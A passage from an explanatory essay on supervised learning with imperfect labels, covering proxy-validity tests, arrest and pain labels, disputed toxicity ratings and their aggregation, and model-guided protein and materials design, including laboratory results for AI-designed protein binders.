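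These results should be compared with care because log loss depends on how common an outcome is. In this dataset, 93% of students are white, so a model that used no information about individual students and gave each a 93% chance of being white would have an average log loss of about 0.25. The same approach would score 0.69 on first-year grades, where half the students are above the median, so the model would appear to predict race better than grades. Converting the scores to probabilities does not remove this effect. AUROC, which does not depend on how common an outcome is, still supports Coston's concern, since the law school model scored 0.89 on race and only 0.63 on first-year grades.

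For the same reason, a useless model can pass the test. If the acceptable outcome is rare and the forbidden one occurs half the time, a model with no information will have a lower loss on the acceptable outcome than on the forbidden one. A developer should therefore also check that the model predicts its intended proxy better than a constant guess does.

Coston's second example is COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. The acceptable proxy was re-arrest within two years. COMPAS did not pass when the forbidden outcome was being under 25, and its AUROC was almost the same for re-arrest (0.70) and age (0.69). It also narrowly failed when the forbidden outcome was race, with a p-value of 0.0255 against a threshold of 0.025.

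Even if COMPAS had passed the test, re-arrest could still be a poor record of crime. Coston calls the test "necessary but not sufficient" for validity, since it compares a model's performance on the chosen proxies with its performance on the alternatives someone thought of. It can't show that the proxies match the real target. The COMPAS data also leave out defendants who stayed in jail, so a pass would be weak evidence about them.

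Whether a test would catch the problem with the health cost algorithm depends on which outcome is treated as forbidden. A test with race as the forbidden outcome would probably have missed it, because the average score was at the 52nd percentile for Black patients and the 50th for white patients, which makes the score a poor guide to a patient's race. A better test would treat illness as the acceptable outcome and cost as the forbidden one, but anyone with the data to run it could also compare scores with illness directly, as Obermeyer and colleagues did.

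### Knee pain and radiologists' grades

Many medical models learn from doctors' judgments. *Machine learning for healthcare that matters* argues that this limits the models to current doctors' performance, and recommends predicting objective outcomes or patients' own reports where possible. It gives the example of a 2021 study in which Emma Pierson and colleagues trained a model on patients' reports of knee pain instead of on radiologists' assessments.

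Black patients with knee arthritis report more pain than other patients, even when radiologists grade their X-rays as equally severe. One explanation is that the extra pain comes from causes outside the knee, such as stress. Another is that the standard grading system misses some of the damage. Researchers developed this system decades ago in white British populations.

To distinguish these explanations, the researchers trained a neural network to predict a patient's pain score from the X-ray alone. They used 25,049 X-rays from 2,877 people and tested the network on 11,320 X-rays from another 1,295 people. If the additional pain had no visible cause in the knee, the network's predictions should have explained no more of the racial gap than the radiologists' grades did.

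Black patients' pain scores were 10.6 points worse on average. Among patients with the same radiologist grade, the gap was still 9.7 points, so the grade accounted for 9% of it. Among patients with the same network prediction, the gap fell to 6.1 points, so the network accounted for 43%. The network also accounted for more of the gaps by income (32%, against 16% for the grade) and education (30%, against 8%).

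The researchers found that the network predicted pain better than the radiologists' grade did even within racial groups, so its advantage did not come only from recognizing a patient's race from the X-ray and predicting more pain for that reason. Networks trained on diverse samples reduced the racial gap 4.9 times as much as the grade did, compared with 2.3 times for networks trained on equally large samples without any Black patients.

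Jure Leskovec, one of the researchers, concludes in Stanford HAI's *A Better Measuring Stick* (2021) that "the pain is in the knee." The study only partly supports this, because more than half of the racial gap remained unexplained. *Machine learning for healthcare that matters* also overstates the result when it says that the model eliminated the disparity. Both the network and the grade were weak predictors of any one person's pain. The network accounted for 16% of the variation between knees, and the grade for 10%.

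The choice of label could affect who gets surgery. If doctors used the network's measure of severity and the total number of severe cases stayed the same, the share of Black patients' knees with both severe pain and severe arthritis would double from 11% to 22%. Whether these additional patients would benefit from a knee replacement is unknown. Reported pain is itself a proxy for treatable damage, but it helped here because it did not depend on the grading system being questioned.

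### Arrests as a record of crime

*On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) explains that courts increasingly use tools that estimate the risk of reoffending by predicting whether someone will be arrested again. Many offenses never lead to an arrest, and some people are arrested without having committed an offense.

A victim survey provides a second measure because it includes crimes that nobody reported. *Estimating the Likelihood of Arrest from Police Records* (Fogliato, Kuchibhotla and colleagues, 2023) uses the US National Crime Victimization Survey to estimate how often victims report different kinds of violent crime. It then gives more weight in police records to the kinds that victims seldom report. If victims report half of the crimes of one kind, each recorded crime of that kind counts as two.

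Researchers found that police learn of about half of violent offenses and that about one in five offenses leads to an arrest. A model trained on arrests would therefore treat most people who commit a single violent offense as if they had committed none. If each offense carries an independent 20% chance of arrest, someone who commits five has a 67% chance of at least one arrest. Arrest data therefore identify frequent offenders more reliably than occasional ones.

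Fogliato and colleagues found only small racial differences in the chance that a violent offense leads to arrest, once they accounted for unreported crimes and the circumstances of the offense. Before they adjusted for circumstances, offenses by white people led to arrest somewhat more often. The main exception was robbery, where arrest still appeared more likely for white offenders. They assumed that crimes with the same recorded characteristics are equally likely to be reported in both datasets, and their estimates changed with the subset of crimes they examined.

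*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) draws a different conclusion from the COMPAS data. It finds a gap of 12% to 19%, depending on the method, between the recorded reoffending rates of otherwise similar Black and white people, and attributes the gap mainly to bias in arrests. It bases this on the gap's similarity to earlier estimates of such bias, which it acknowledges is not conclusive evidence. Arrest records alone cannot show whether the gap comes from biased policing or from differences in behavior that the data omit, just as a low recorded disease rate cannot show whether people are healthy or undiagnosed.

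Both results could be right, because they concern different kinds of crime. Fogliato and colleagues studied violent crimes, where a victim can usually describe the offender. Drug possession has no victim to report it or answer a survey, so recorded cases depend much more on where police look. Arrests may therefore be a tolerable proxy for comparing violent offending between racial groups but a poor one for comparing drug offending. A tool that predicts any new arrest combines both kinds of offense.

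### When a proxy is good enough

Nearly every label is a proxy to some degree. A blood test stands in for diabetes, a grade for what a student has learned, and a rater's approval for the quality of a chatbot's answer. Refusing to use proxies would rule out most supervised learning, so a developer needs to know when one is good enough. Splitting the label into the target and a gap helps to answer this:

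E[label | x] = E[target | x] + E[gap | x]

A flexible model trained on enough data approaches the left side. If the gap is small for every kind of case, the model's estimates are close to the target. If the gap is large but the same for everyone, the estimates are wrong but the ranking is still right, which is enough for choosing patients for a program. Costs would have ranked patients correctly if each chronic condition had led to the same spending regardless of who had it.

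The gap between cost and illness does damage when it differs between the people being compared. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, tested this by altering the training data in seven datasets while leaving the test data unchanged. In some runs they removed members of a disadvantaged group, and in others they changed some of that group's favorable labels to unfavorable ones. Removing people did less harm than researchers usually assume. Changing the labels could do far more, especially when other inputs revealed who belonged to the group. The results are limited by the test labels, which came from the original datasets, including COMPAS, and may already have been faulty.

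To establish that the gap between a proxy and its target is small or evenly spread, a developer has to measure the target in at least some cases. Relatively few may be enough, since records from a single hospital exposed a fault in an algorithm used across the country. Guessing is unreliable because even the direction of the gap can be surprising, as it was for anemia in the UK Biobank records. The developer also has to measure the gap within each group, because a proxy can track its target closely overall and still fail one group badly.

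## Toxic comments and labels that people dispute

Websites have to keep or remove each comment, and the large ones receive too many for people to read, so they train classifiers on comments that people have labeled. Two careful readers can agree on what a comment means and still disagree about whether it is acceptable. Developers therefore cannot check these labels the way they can check whether health care costs are a good proxy for illness, by examining some of the patients. The labels also differ from the experts' judgments about coma patients, which were guesses about something that would have either happened or not.

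### How comments get their labels

Jigsaw, a unit of Google, released 1.8 million comments for training toxicity classifiers. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) reports that between 4 and 10 people judged whether each comment was toxic, and that the most uncertain comments went to the most people. Developers usually use the majority's answer as the label, both for training and for testing on held-out comments. Some raters are now programs. In *PersonaHate* (2026), six AI judges each classified all 791,283 texts, and a text was labeled hate speech if at least four of them classified it that way.

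Some disagreement among raters comes from carelessness, as when a rater misreads a comment or clicks the wrong button. Some comes from unclear instructions, which might not specify, for instance, whether swearing between friends counts as toxic. But raters who understand the instructions can still disagree about what is toxic.

Asking people about the same comment twice helps detect carelessness, since a slip is unlikely to recur. It won't reveal unclear instructions, because someone who has misunderstood them will probably make the same mistake again. A developer can rewrite the instructions and see whether agreement improves, but in one study that Gordon and colleagues cite, giving raters a definition of hate speech did little to help. They also note that expert moderators of a popular Reddit forum disagreed with each other on 29% of removed posts.

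Narrower categories may help when a word such as "hateful" covers several things. *Beyond Hate* (2026) separates uncivil speech from intolerant speech, since a post can be rude without attacking a group. But raters often split across the narrower categories with no clear majority, and a majority vote then discards many of their labels.

### Estimating who is reliable without an answer key

Suppose every comment has a correct label, and three raters each find it 80% of the time, independently of one another. All three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time. If the three raters always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80% of the time, and adding more raters who make those same mistakes doesn't help.

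A majority vote gives every rater equal weight, although some are better than others. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate each rater's reliability when the true answers are unavailable. Dawid and Skene were working on errors in patient records, but their model has since become a standard tool for combining the answers of paid online raters. Applied to comments, the model assumes that each one has a hidden true label, and it includes how common toxic comments are and how often each rater makes each kind of error.

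Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give an example that applies equally well to toxicity. Suppose that 20% of comments are toxic and three raters with the following error tables judge one comment.

| Rater | Calls toxic comments toxic | Calls harmless comments toxic | Answer on this comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 40% | Toxic |
| B | 65% | 30% | Toxic |
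| C | 90% | 20% | Harmless |

The chance that a comment is toxic and receives these three answers is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975. The chance that it is harmless and receives them is 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768. Dividing the first number by the sum of the two gives an 11% probability that the comment is toxic, even though two of the three raters called it toxic. The probability is low because only 20% of comments in this example are toxic, A and B often call harmless comments toxic, and C seldom misses a toxic one.

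In practice nobody knows the error tables in advance, so the algorithm alternates between estimating the labels and estimating the tables.

1. Give each comment a provisional probability of being toxic, such as the share of its raters who said so.
2. Treat these probabilities as correct, and use them to estimate how common toxic comments are and how often each rater makes each kind of error.
3. Recalculate each comment's probability from the new error tables, as in the example.
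4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

The procedure sometimes gets stuck on estimates that no small change would improve but that are not the best overall, so the result can depend on the starting point. *Spectral Methods meet EM* (2014) gives a way to choose a better one.

The method can work well when a correct answer exists. Passonneau and Carpenter applied it to the meanings of words in sentences, with up to 25 paid online raters per sentence. It gave confident labels for most sentences, even for words on which trained annotators had often disagreed.

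### What the Dawid-Skene model assumes

The model cannot distinguish a set of labels from its exact reverse. If 20% of comments are toxic and three raters are each right 80% of the time, the chance that they answer "toxic, toxic, harmless" is

0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.0512

Now suppose that 80% of comments are toxic and that each rater is right only 20% of the time. The calculation has the same two terms in the opposite order, so the probability is again 0.0512. The two descriptions give the same probability for every pattern of answers, so more data cannot show which is correct. The developer has to assume that raters mostly do better than chance, which is usually reasonable. Passonneau and Carpenter warn that the model "cannot separate the truth from the lies" if too many raters give deliberately wrong answers.

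The model also assumes that raters make errors independently given the true label, which *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls "a simplified version of reality." If three raters always give the same answer and are right 80% of the time, the model fits their answers best when it treats each rater as 100% accurate. AI judges trained on similar text may be especially prone to sharing errors in this way.

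For toxicity, the most doubtful assumption is that each comment has one true label. Suppose that 100 raters judge a joke and 60 call it toxic. If the model estimates that each rater is right 80% of the time, and toxic and harmless comments are equally common, it will put the odds that the true label is "toxic" at 4²⁰ to 1, about a trillion to one. It treats the 40 raters who disagree as mistaken. If they consistently hold a minority view, the model will also lower its estimates of their reliability and give their ratings of other comments less weight.

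A simpler estimate avoids this by describing the raters instead of a hidden truth. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, scored classifiers against both kinds of estimate. Its simpler estimate is (k + 1)/(N + 2), where k of N raters apply the label. For the joke, this gives 61/102, or about 60%. This estimates the share of people who would call the joke toxic, while the near-certainty from Dawid-Skene is about whether the joke is truly toxic, which may not have a correct answer.

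### Accuracy judged by individual people

Gordon and colleagues asked how well a classifier does when its answers are compared with individual people's views instead of the majority label. They wanted each person's settled view, meaning the answer that person would give most often if asked many times. If someone departs from their settled view with probability p, two of their answers to the same question will differ with probability

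r = 2p(1 − p)

The Jigsaw data include 100,696 repeated ratings, so Gordon and colleagues could measure how often people contradicted themselves (r) and solve for the chance that a rating differs from the rater's settled view (p). Among comments that 55% to 60% of raters called toxic, r was 29.1%, which makes p about 18%. Correcting for this changes a recorded split of 60 to 40 into a split of about 65 to 35 in settled views.

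They then considered an imaginary classifier that always gives the majority's answer. Its AUROC was 1 against majority labels but 0.73 against individuals' settled views. When it flagged a comment, 77% of people's settled views agreed, but it caught only 49% of all the settled views that a comment was toxic. A real classifier's AUROC fell from 0.97 against majority labels to 0.73 against settled views. The same correction lowered the accuracy of a perfect majority classifier to 63% for the credibility of news articles, but only to 91% for recognizing objects in images and 99.7% for the meanings of words.

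Gordon and colleagues describe these as the highest scores any classifier could reach. That is right for accuracy but not for AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks comments. A model that ranked comments by the share of people who find them toxic could have an AUROC above 0.73. Using it to remove comments would still require a cutoff, and some people would disagree with whichever cutoff was chosen.

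These results also help show how much of the disagreement comes from carelessness. Without a correction for inconsistency, the majority classifier's AUROC is 0.70. The correction raises it to 0.73, or to 0.81 with a different way of estimating p, so inconsistency explains between 12% and 36% of the drop from a perfect score. The rest could come from unclear instructions or real differences of opinion, because people give the same answer again in both cases.

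### How far inconsistent people can be predicted

If raters are inconsistent, no model can predict their answers perfectly. Cortes, Jackel and Chiang (1994), in *Limits on Learning Machine Accuracy Imposed by Data Quality*, made the general point about random errors in a database, using failures in telecommunication lines. Sifar and Srivastava (2021), in *Imprecise oracles impose limits to predictability in supervised learning*, measured the inconsistency directly in experiments about money, and mentioned toxic tweets only as an example.

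In one experiment, 58 people chose between safe and risky payoffs in 30 problems a week, and some problems reappeared one or two weeks later. People's two answers agreed only slightly more often than chance, with a median kappa of 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The share of people who took the risk was more stable, with a correlation between the first and second occasions of 0.78 after one week and 0.67 after two. Yet the published correlations between the best models of such choices and human answers were higher, at 0.92 to 0.95. Sifar and Srivastava suspect that researchers had fitted these models too closely to the tournament data used to compare them.

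However, a model can legitimately predict people's answers better than their own earlier answers do, because those earlier answers are noisy too. Someone who gives their settled answer 90% of the time will agree with themselves 82% of the time, while a model that always predicts the settled answer will be right 90% of the time. For correlations, the corresponding limit is the square root of the repeat correlation, and that limit is between 0.82 and 0.88 here. The published figures are still higher, but they came from other groups of people, whose averages may have been less noisy. On Sifar and Srivastava's data, a standard model reached only 0.69.

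The same reasoning gives a rough limit on accuracy for toxicity. The average p in the Jigsaw data is about 12%, so even a model that correctly predicted every rater's settled view would match only about 88% of the recorded ratings.

### Choosing a jury

If raters have settled but different views, a developer can predict each person's view and then decide whose views to count. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that does this. Like a film recommendation service, it uses a person's past ratings and those of similar people to predict how that person would rate a new comment. A moderator specifies the makeup of a 12-person jury, for example six women and six men. The system draws many juries that fit the description, predicts each juror's rating, averages the ratings within each jury and reports the median of those averages.

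The training data contained 107,620 comments, each rated from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic) by five of 17,280 people. When Gordon and colleagues counted any rating of 1 or more as toxic, raters disagreed 35.9% of the time. The system's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary classifier that makes one prediction per comment. A version given only raters' demographic groups was off by 0.81, so much of the improvement came from information about individual raters. When predicting the average rating of ten people, the system was off by 0.27, compared with 0.41 for the ordinary classifier.

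The ordinary classifier also has an implicit jury, the raters who labeled its training data, 74% of whom were white. Its error was 1.12 points for Black raters and 0.87 for white raters, while the jury system's errors were 0.65 and 0.60. Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators from Discord and Reddit to design juries for an imaginary platform. The 16 usable juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members as the implicit jury, and using them changed the classification of 14% of comments.

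The change could matter a good deal on borderline comments. Suppose one group would rate a comment 1.6 on average, another would rate it 0.7, and the site removes comments with an average above 1. A jury with six members from each group averages 1.15, so the site removes the comment. A jury with four members from the first group and eight from the second averages exactly 1, so the comment stays.

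The 14% figure shows that the choice of jury matters, but not that the moderators' juries were better. The jurors' responses were also only the system's predictions. The people it modeled never saw the new comments, and it can be wrong about what they would have said.

### Training on the full spread of labels

A simpler option is to train a model to predict the share of people who would choose each label, known as a soft label. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition in which 15 teams predicted soft labels, individual raters' answers, or both. The competition covered irony, sarcasm, paraphrases and logical inference, which people also disagree about, but not toxicity.

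The three best teams first predicted each rater's answers, then combined the predictions into soft labels. The second-place team, described in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025), showed a language model examples of each rater's earlier answers. The winning team found that such examples helped far more than demographic information did.

The gains on irony were modest. The winning system's estimate of the percentage of people who would call a reply ironic was off by about 21 points on average, compared with about 26 for a baseline that predicted the most common spread of answers for every reply. On individual answers, the winner was wrong 28.9% of the time, compared with 31.6% for always guessing the most common answer. No other team clearly beat that guess. Every rater in the test had also appeared in the training data, so the results are weak evidence of how well the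 systems would predict new people's answers.

*BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) tested a method that works well in mathematics and coding, in which a model writes several solutions and a second model picks the one with the soundest steps. That success did not carry over to disputed labels, perhaps because sound reasoning about a joke need not show how many people will find it ironic.

Results on hate speech are also mixed. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) used 20,148 posts, each labeled by three raters as hate speech, offensive or normal. One model learned from majority labels, another from soft labels, and a third had a separate output for each of 106 raters. According to the paper's abstract, when raters were divided between "hate speech" and "offensive", the majority model was more confident in its errors than the per-rater model (0.71 against 0.50). But the per-rater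 model was right on only 24.5% of the disputed offensive posts, and three attempts to fix the problem failed. The paper concludes that developers need to change how they collect labels. Judging a model right or wrong on a disputed post also requires a correct label, which is what the raters disagree about.

### Removing or keeping a comment

Some people think a site should enforce one standard and treat disagreement among raters as noise. In their view, a rater's job is to apply the site's rules, and users deserve the same treatment whoever reviews their comment. They would have the site write clearer rules, train its raters, use a method like Dawid-Skene to find the unreliable ones, and remove comments that break the rules. This works well against carelessness and often against unclear instructions. It works less well when a rule contains a word such as "demeaning", because people who accept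 the rule can still disagree about what it covers. Even the Reddit moderators, who were experts, disagreed on 29% of removed posts.

The case for keeping the disagreement is that a majority label throws away information the site needs. Suppose that a share s of readers find a comment toxic. Let K be the harm of keeping it for each of those readers, and R the harm of removing it for each of the others. Removal does less harm overall when

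s > R / (R + K)

If K is three times R, the site should remove any comment that more than 25% of readers find toxic. The site can't apply this rule with majority labels, because a comment that 30% of readers find toxic gets the same label as one that nobody finds toxic. A soft label also lets the site send closely divided cases to a person or put them behind a warning. *Negative Ontology of True Target for Machine Learning* (Yang, 2026) proposes that developers assume that no true label objectively exists. This assumption seems stronger than necessary, since a rater who clicks the wrong button has still made an error.

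The formula doesn't determine how large K and R are or which readers to count, which is why others regard the choice as political. *Jury Learning* takes this position and argues that developers should state openly whose judgment their classifier follows. A site for gay and transgender people might reasonably give its own members most of the seats on the jury when a comment is about them. Giving every reader an equal vote is also a choice, and it can leave a small group exposed to abuse that most readers don't notice. But a moderator who picks the jury can also pick the result, and people outside the favored groups may see no reason to accept it. Developers can measure how many verdicts change with the jury, but that can't settle which jury has the right to decide.

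Sites can avoid part of this dispute by letting readers choose their own filters. *Designing toxic content classification for a diversity of perspectives* tested Perspective, a toxicity-scoring service. Only half of the participants agreed that comments were toxic when Perspective rated them 90% likely to be, and setting a separate cutoff for each person improved accuracy for individuals by 86%. A personal filter can hide a comment from someone who doesn't want to see it, but the site still has to decide whether the comment should stay up for everyone else. That decision matters most when the comment encourages other people to harass someone.

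## Designing proteins and materials from records of past ones

A laboratory can measure the shape of a protein, whereas no measurement can settle whether a joke is toxic. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional structure, which largely determines what the protein does. Reading the sequence is easy, but measuring the structure can take months. Biologists collect these measurements in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which held about 170,000 structures by 2020. The archive made possible a major success of supervised learning, in which the sequence was the input and the structure was the label.

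### A blind test of structure prediction

Since 1994, researchers have tested their methods for predicting protein structure every two years in a contest called CASP. Laboratories that have solved a protein's structure but not yet published it give the organizers the protein's sequence. Contestants predict the structure, and independent assessors compare each prediction with the measurements without knowing who made the prediction. This is an unusually trustworthy held-out test because nobody can train on unpublished answers.

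To compute GDT_TS, a common score for predicted protein structures, researchers lay the predicted structure over the measured one and find the percentages of amino acids that fall within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their correct positions (an ångström is a tenth of a nanometer). The score is the average of the four percentages. In 2020 AlphaFold2, a neural network from Google DeepMind, reached a median score of 92.4 out of 100, close to the accuracy of laboratory measurement.

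By the 2024 contest, predicting the structures of single proteins had become almost routine. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* that the best prediction had the right overall fold for every protein part they assessed. Predictions matched the measurements less well where the measured structure was of poor quality, so some of the remaining disagreements may be due to errors in the measurements. Groups of proteins that bind to each other are harder to predict, and most contestants were bad at picking the best of their own predictions.

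The latest contest ended in Rome in November 2026. In *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, written for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, 毛 and 杨 (2026) report that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and antibody complexes. The team's system runs several prediction programs side by side and chooses among their candidate structures.

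These methods get much of their information from evolution. Accuracy tends to be higher when databases contain many related sequences, because related proteins usually fold alike. This information is less helpful for sequences that nature never produced. Yuan and colleagues describe a fragment of a virus protein that a laboratory had cut at an unnatural point. The cut probably made one end fold back on the rest, and most contestants failed to predict this. They also cite findings that AlphaFold2 is insensitive to mutations, so it may predict nearly the same structure even when a mutation has ruined the protein. This is often acceptable to a biologist studying a natural protein, but it is a bigger problem for an engineer who wants to know which of a thousand altered sequences will work.

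### Searching for the highest score

In a design problem, the engineer chooses the input, as with the alloy at the start. The standard method has four steps.

1. Collect past designs and their measured performance.
2. Train a model to predict performance from the design.
3. Search for the designs with the highest predicted performance, by adjusting promising ones step by step or by generating many and keeping the best.
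4. Make the winners and test them in a laboratory.

Offline optimization searches for new designs using only a fixed set of records, with no new measurements. Kim, Gu and Yuan (2025) warn in *Offline Model-Based Optimization* that the model's errors in regions without data can lead the search to designs that are predicted to be good but are not.

Another approach is to train a generative model to produce a design for any requested performance. This avoids an explicit search, but the model must still extrapolate beyond its data when the requested performance is better than any on record.

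### Why the winning score is too high

Overestimation does not require a biased model. Suppose that the true quality q of the candidate designs follows a standard normal distribution, so the average design has quality 0 and about one in 44 exceeds 2. The model gives each design the score

s = q + e

where e is an independent error that is also standard normal. The errors average zero, so a test on randomly chosen designs would find no bias.

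The scores have a variance of 2 and therefore a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 standard normal values is 3.24 on average, so the highest of 1,000 scores is about 3.24 × 1.41, or 4.6. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread of scores, so on average each accounts for half of a high score, and the winning design has a true quality of about 2.3. In general,

E[q | s] = s × (variance of q) / (variance of q + variance of e)

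With a million candidates, the winner's expected score rises to 6.9 and its true quality to 3.4. The larger search finds a better design, but the overestimate grows from 2.3 to 3.4.

A developer who knew both variances could correct the forecast by halving every score, but the same design would still rank first. A flexible model with unlimited data would learn the correction, because its predictions converge to the average label for each input, but real records are limited, especially for designs unlike the old ones.

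The gain from searching can disappear if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution. The table compares normal errors with errors from a Cauchy distribution, under which the chance of an error larger than t shrinks only in proportion to 1/t.

| Candidates searched | Winner's score, normal errors | Winner's true quality, normal errors | Winner's true quality, Cauchy errors |
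|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | less than 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | less than 0.0001 |

With 1,000 candidates and Cauchy errors, the largest error is typically in the hundreds, while quality varies by only a few points. The design with the largest error is selected almost regardless of its quality, so it is no better on average than a design picked at random. Searching a small number of candidates does give some improvement over a random pick.

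Real errors are probably not as extreme as this, and many models give scores with a fixed maximum, which limits how large an error can be. But a held-out test of ordinary size provides little evidence about rare, large errors. If the model is badly wrong about one design in 10,000, a test on 500 designs has only a 5% chance of including such a case. A search through a million designs will include about 100 such cases, and it will favor those the model overrates.

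### Accurate on average and useless for design

Suppose a product has 20 optional ingredients, and so about a million possible recipes. All of them have quality 0.5 except one, which has quality 1. A model that predicts 0.5 for every recipe is almost perfectly accurate and will pass any held-out test of reasonable size, but it can't help find the good recipe.

*Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews proofs that even some better-behaved problems have this difficulty. One proof concerns convex functions, which are shaped like a bowl and are easy to minimize if you can measure their value at points you choose. For a certain class of convex functions with values between 0 and 1, a model can learn to predict the values accurately on average from a reasonable number of random samples. But no algorithm can use such samples to find a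 point whose value is guaranteed to be much less than 0.5 above the minimum, because the location of the minimum depends on a small part of the function that can't be learned from the samples.

These are worst-case results, so they don't imply that searching for an alloy is hopeless. Qian and colleagues also prove that in several standard problems, the model needs to be accurate only at the points the search algorithm visits on its way to the answer. That is a much weaker requirement than accuracy everywhere, but a developer with only past records may not know whether the model meets it.

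### Making the search safer

The simplest remedy is to penalize unfamiliar designs. If u(x) measures how uncertain the model is about design x, the search can maximize

s(x) − λu(x)

instead of the score alone, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1, a design with a predicted strength of 6 and an uncertainty of 0.5 beats one with a predicted strength of 8 and an uncertainty of 3. The penalty cannot distinguish a design that is unfamiliar and bad from one that is unfamiliar and excellent, so a strong penalty keeps the search close to what engineers already have. The estimate of uncertainty also comes from a model and can be wrong in the same places.

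An ensemble averages the scores of several models. If three models have independent errors of the same size as before, averaging cuts the variance of the error to a third, and the true quality of the top-scoring design out of 1,000 rises from 2.3 to 2.8. If all three make the same errors, averaging doesn't help, just as additional raters don't help when they all make the same mistakes. Models trained on the same archive of structures probably share some errors but not all, so the gain from averaging them would be between these two cases.

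Qian and colleagues instead used the past records to construct plausible paths from poor designs to better ones, then trained a generative model on those paths. Their method had the best average rank, 3.1, among 25 methods on five tasks from Design-Bench, a standard set of offline problems. Scoring methods on such benchmarks requires the true quality of designs that nobody has made, which Design-Bench's superconductor task estimates with another model trained on past measurements. A method can therefore score well on that task by finding materials that both its own model and the scoring model overrate.

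Laboratory tests are the most dependable remedy because they measure quality directly. In the example with normal errors, suppose the developer makes and tests the 30 designs with the highest scores out of 1,000 and keeps the one that performs best. The expected quality of that design is just over 3.1, compared with 2.3 for the top-scoring design and 3.2 if the developer had made and tested all 1,000. A mediocre model followed by 30 reliable tests is therefore nearly as good as a perfect model. The developer can also add the test results to the training data, which corrects the model on exactly the designs the search favored, and then search again.

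### Protein binders in the laboratory

Protein design now has enough laboratory results to show how well this works. Much of the work concerns binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target, such as a molecule on the surface of a cancer cell. Designers typically generate thousands of candidate shapes, find amino acid sequences that should fold into them, and use a structure predictor such as AlphaFold to predict the structure of each candidate together with its target. They score each candidate by the predictor's confidence that the two fit together. They are therefore evaluating artificial proteins with a model trained by supervised learning on natural ones.

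Early projects had to test 10,000 to 100,000 designs to find binders, but recent methods need far fewer. *One shot design of functional protein binders with BindCraft* (2025) reports that 10% to 100% of its designs worked, depending on the target. *PXDesign* reports 17% to 82% on six of seven targets. *Latent-X* (2025), from the company Latent Labs, reports over 90% for macrocyclic peptides (small ring-shaped molecules) on every target tested, with 30 to 100 designs tested per target.

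The methods can't be ranked fairly by these numbers, because the targets differ in difficulty and the standards for success also vary. Liu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *ProtDBench*, found a similar problem in the scores that researchers report before any laboratory test. Studies evaluate designs with different predictors, cutoffs and definitions of success, so their results are hard to compare.

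The most detailed results come from the AI company Anthropic. In *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, Shanehsazzadeh (2026) gave two of the company's language models a 16,000-word guide to binder design, a computing budget and a list of 16 targets. The models chose where on each target to bind, installed and ran open-source design programs, and returned 30 ranked designs per target. People made none of the design decisions. Two outside laboratories then made and tested the designs without knowing how the models had ranked them. One target clumped together during testing and gave no usable results.

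Of 1,320 designs against the other 15 targets, 354 (27%) bound. Counting only tight binders, those with a dissociation constant below 100 nanomolar, would lower the success rate to 15%, so the rate depends heavily on how success is defined. Results also varied widely between targets. Seventy-two of 90 designs bound TREM2, a receptor on immune cells, while none of 90 bound MBP, a bacterial protein that the study included as a test.

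This failure would have been hard to predict from the scores. The median scores for designs against MBP and the two other least successful targets were between 0.68 and 0.70, compared with 0.72 for VEGF-A, where 54 of 90 designs bound. Selecting designs for high scores leaves only small differences between them, so targets on which the predictor is wrong can have scores similar to those on which it is right.

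Within a target, the scores were more useful. In 41 ranked lists of 30 designs, the top design bound 49% of the time, compared with 28% for all designs. Shanehsazzadeh measured the quality of the ranking by average precision, which is the share of binders among the designs ranked at or above each binder, averaged over all binders. A random order would have scored about 0.31, and the predictors used in the search scored 0.52. Seven other predictors, which were not used in the ranking score, together scored 0.57. The search may have weakened the first group's ability to tell good designs from bad, or an ensemble of seven may simply be better than one of three.

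Direct evidence also supports ensembles. On 3,532 designs from earlier studies, of which 391 bound, an ensemble of three newer predictors reached an average precision of 0.66, compared with 0.55 for the best single predictor in an earlier analysis. The improvement could be small, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.02 to 0.26, and part of it comes from using newer models rather than from combining them.

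The AI's designs bound their target more often than human designers' did, but the comparison is rough. In an open competition to design proteins that bind RBX1, part of the cell's system for disposing of proteins, 9 of 245 entries of the same general kind bound. In Anthropic's study, 28 of 90 designs did, or 23 by the competition's counting method. However, the language models' reading list included reports from that competition, and the competition's entrants ranged from experts to amateurs.

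Even laboratory results can be wrong. The two laboratories agreed on 89% of the 1,235 designs they both measured. Errors at that rate matter little when comparing methods over hundreds of designs, and researchers can retest any particular design that matters to them.

### The A-Lab dispute

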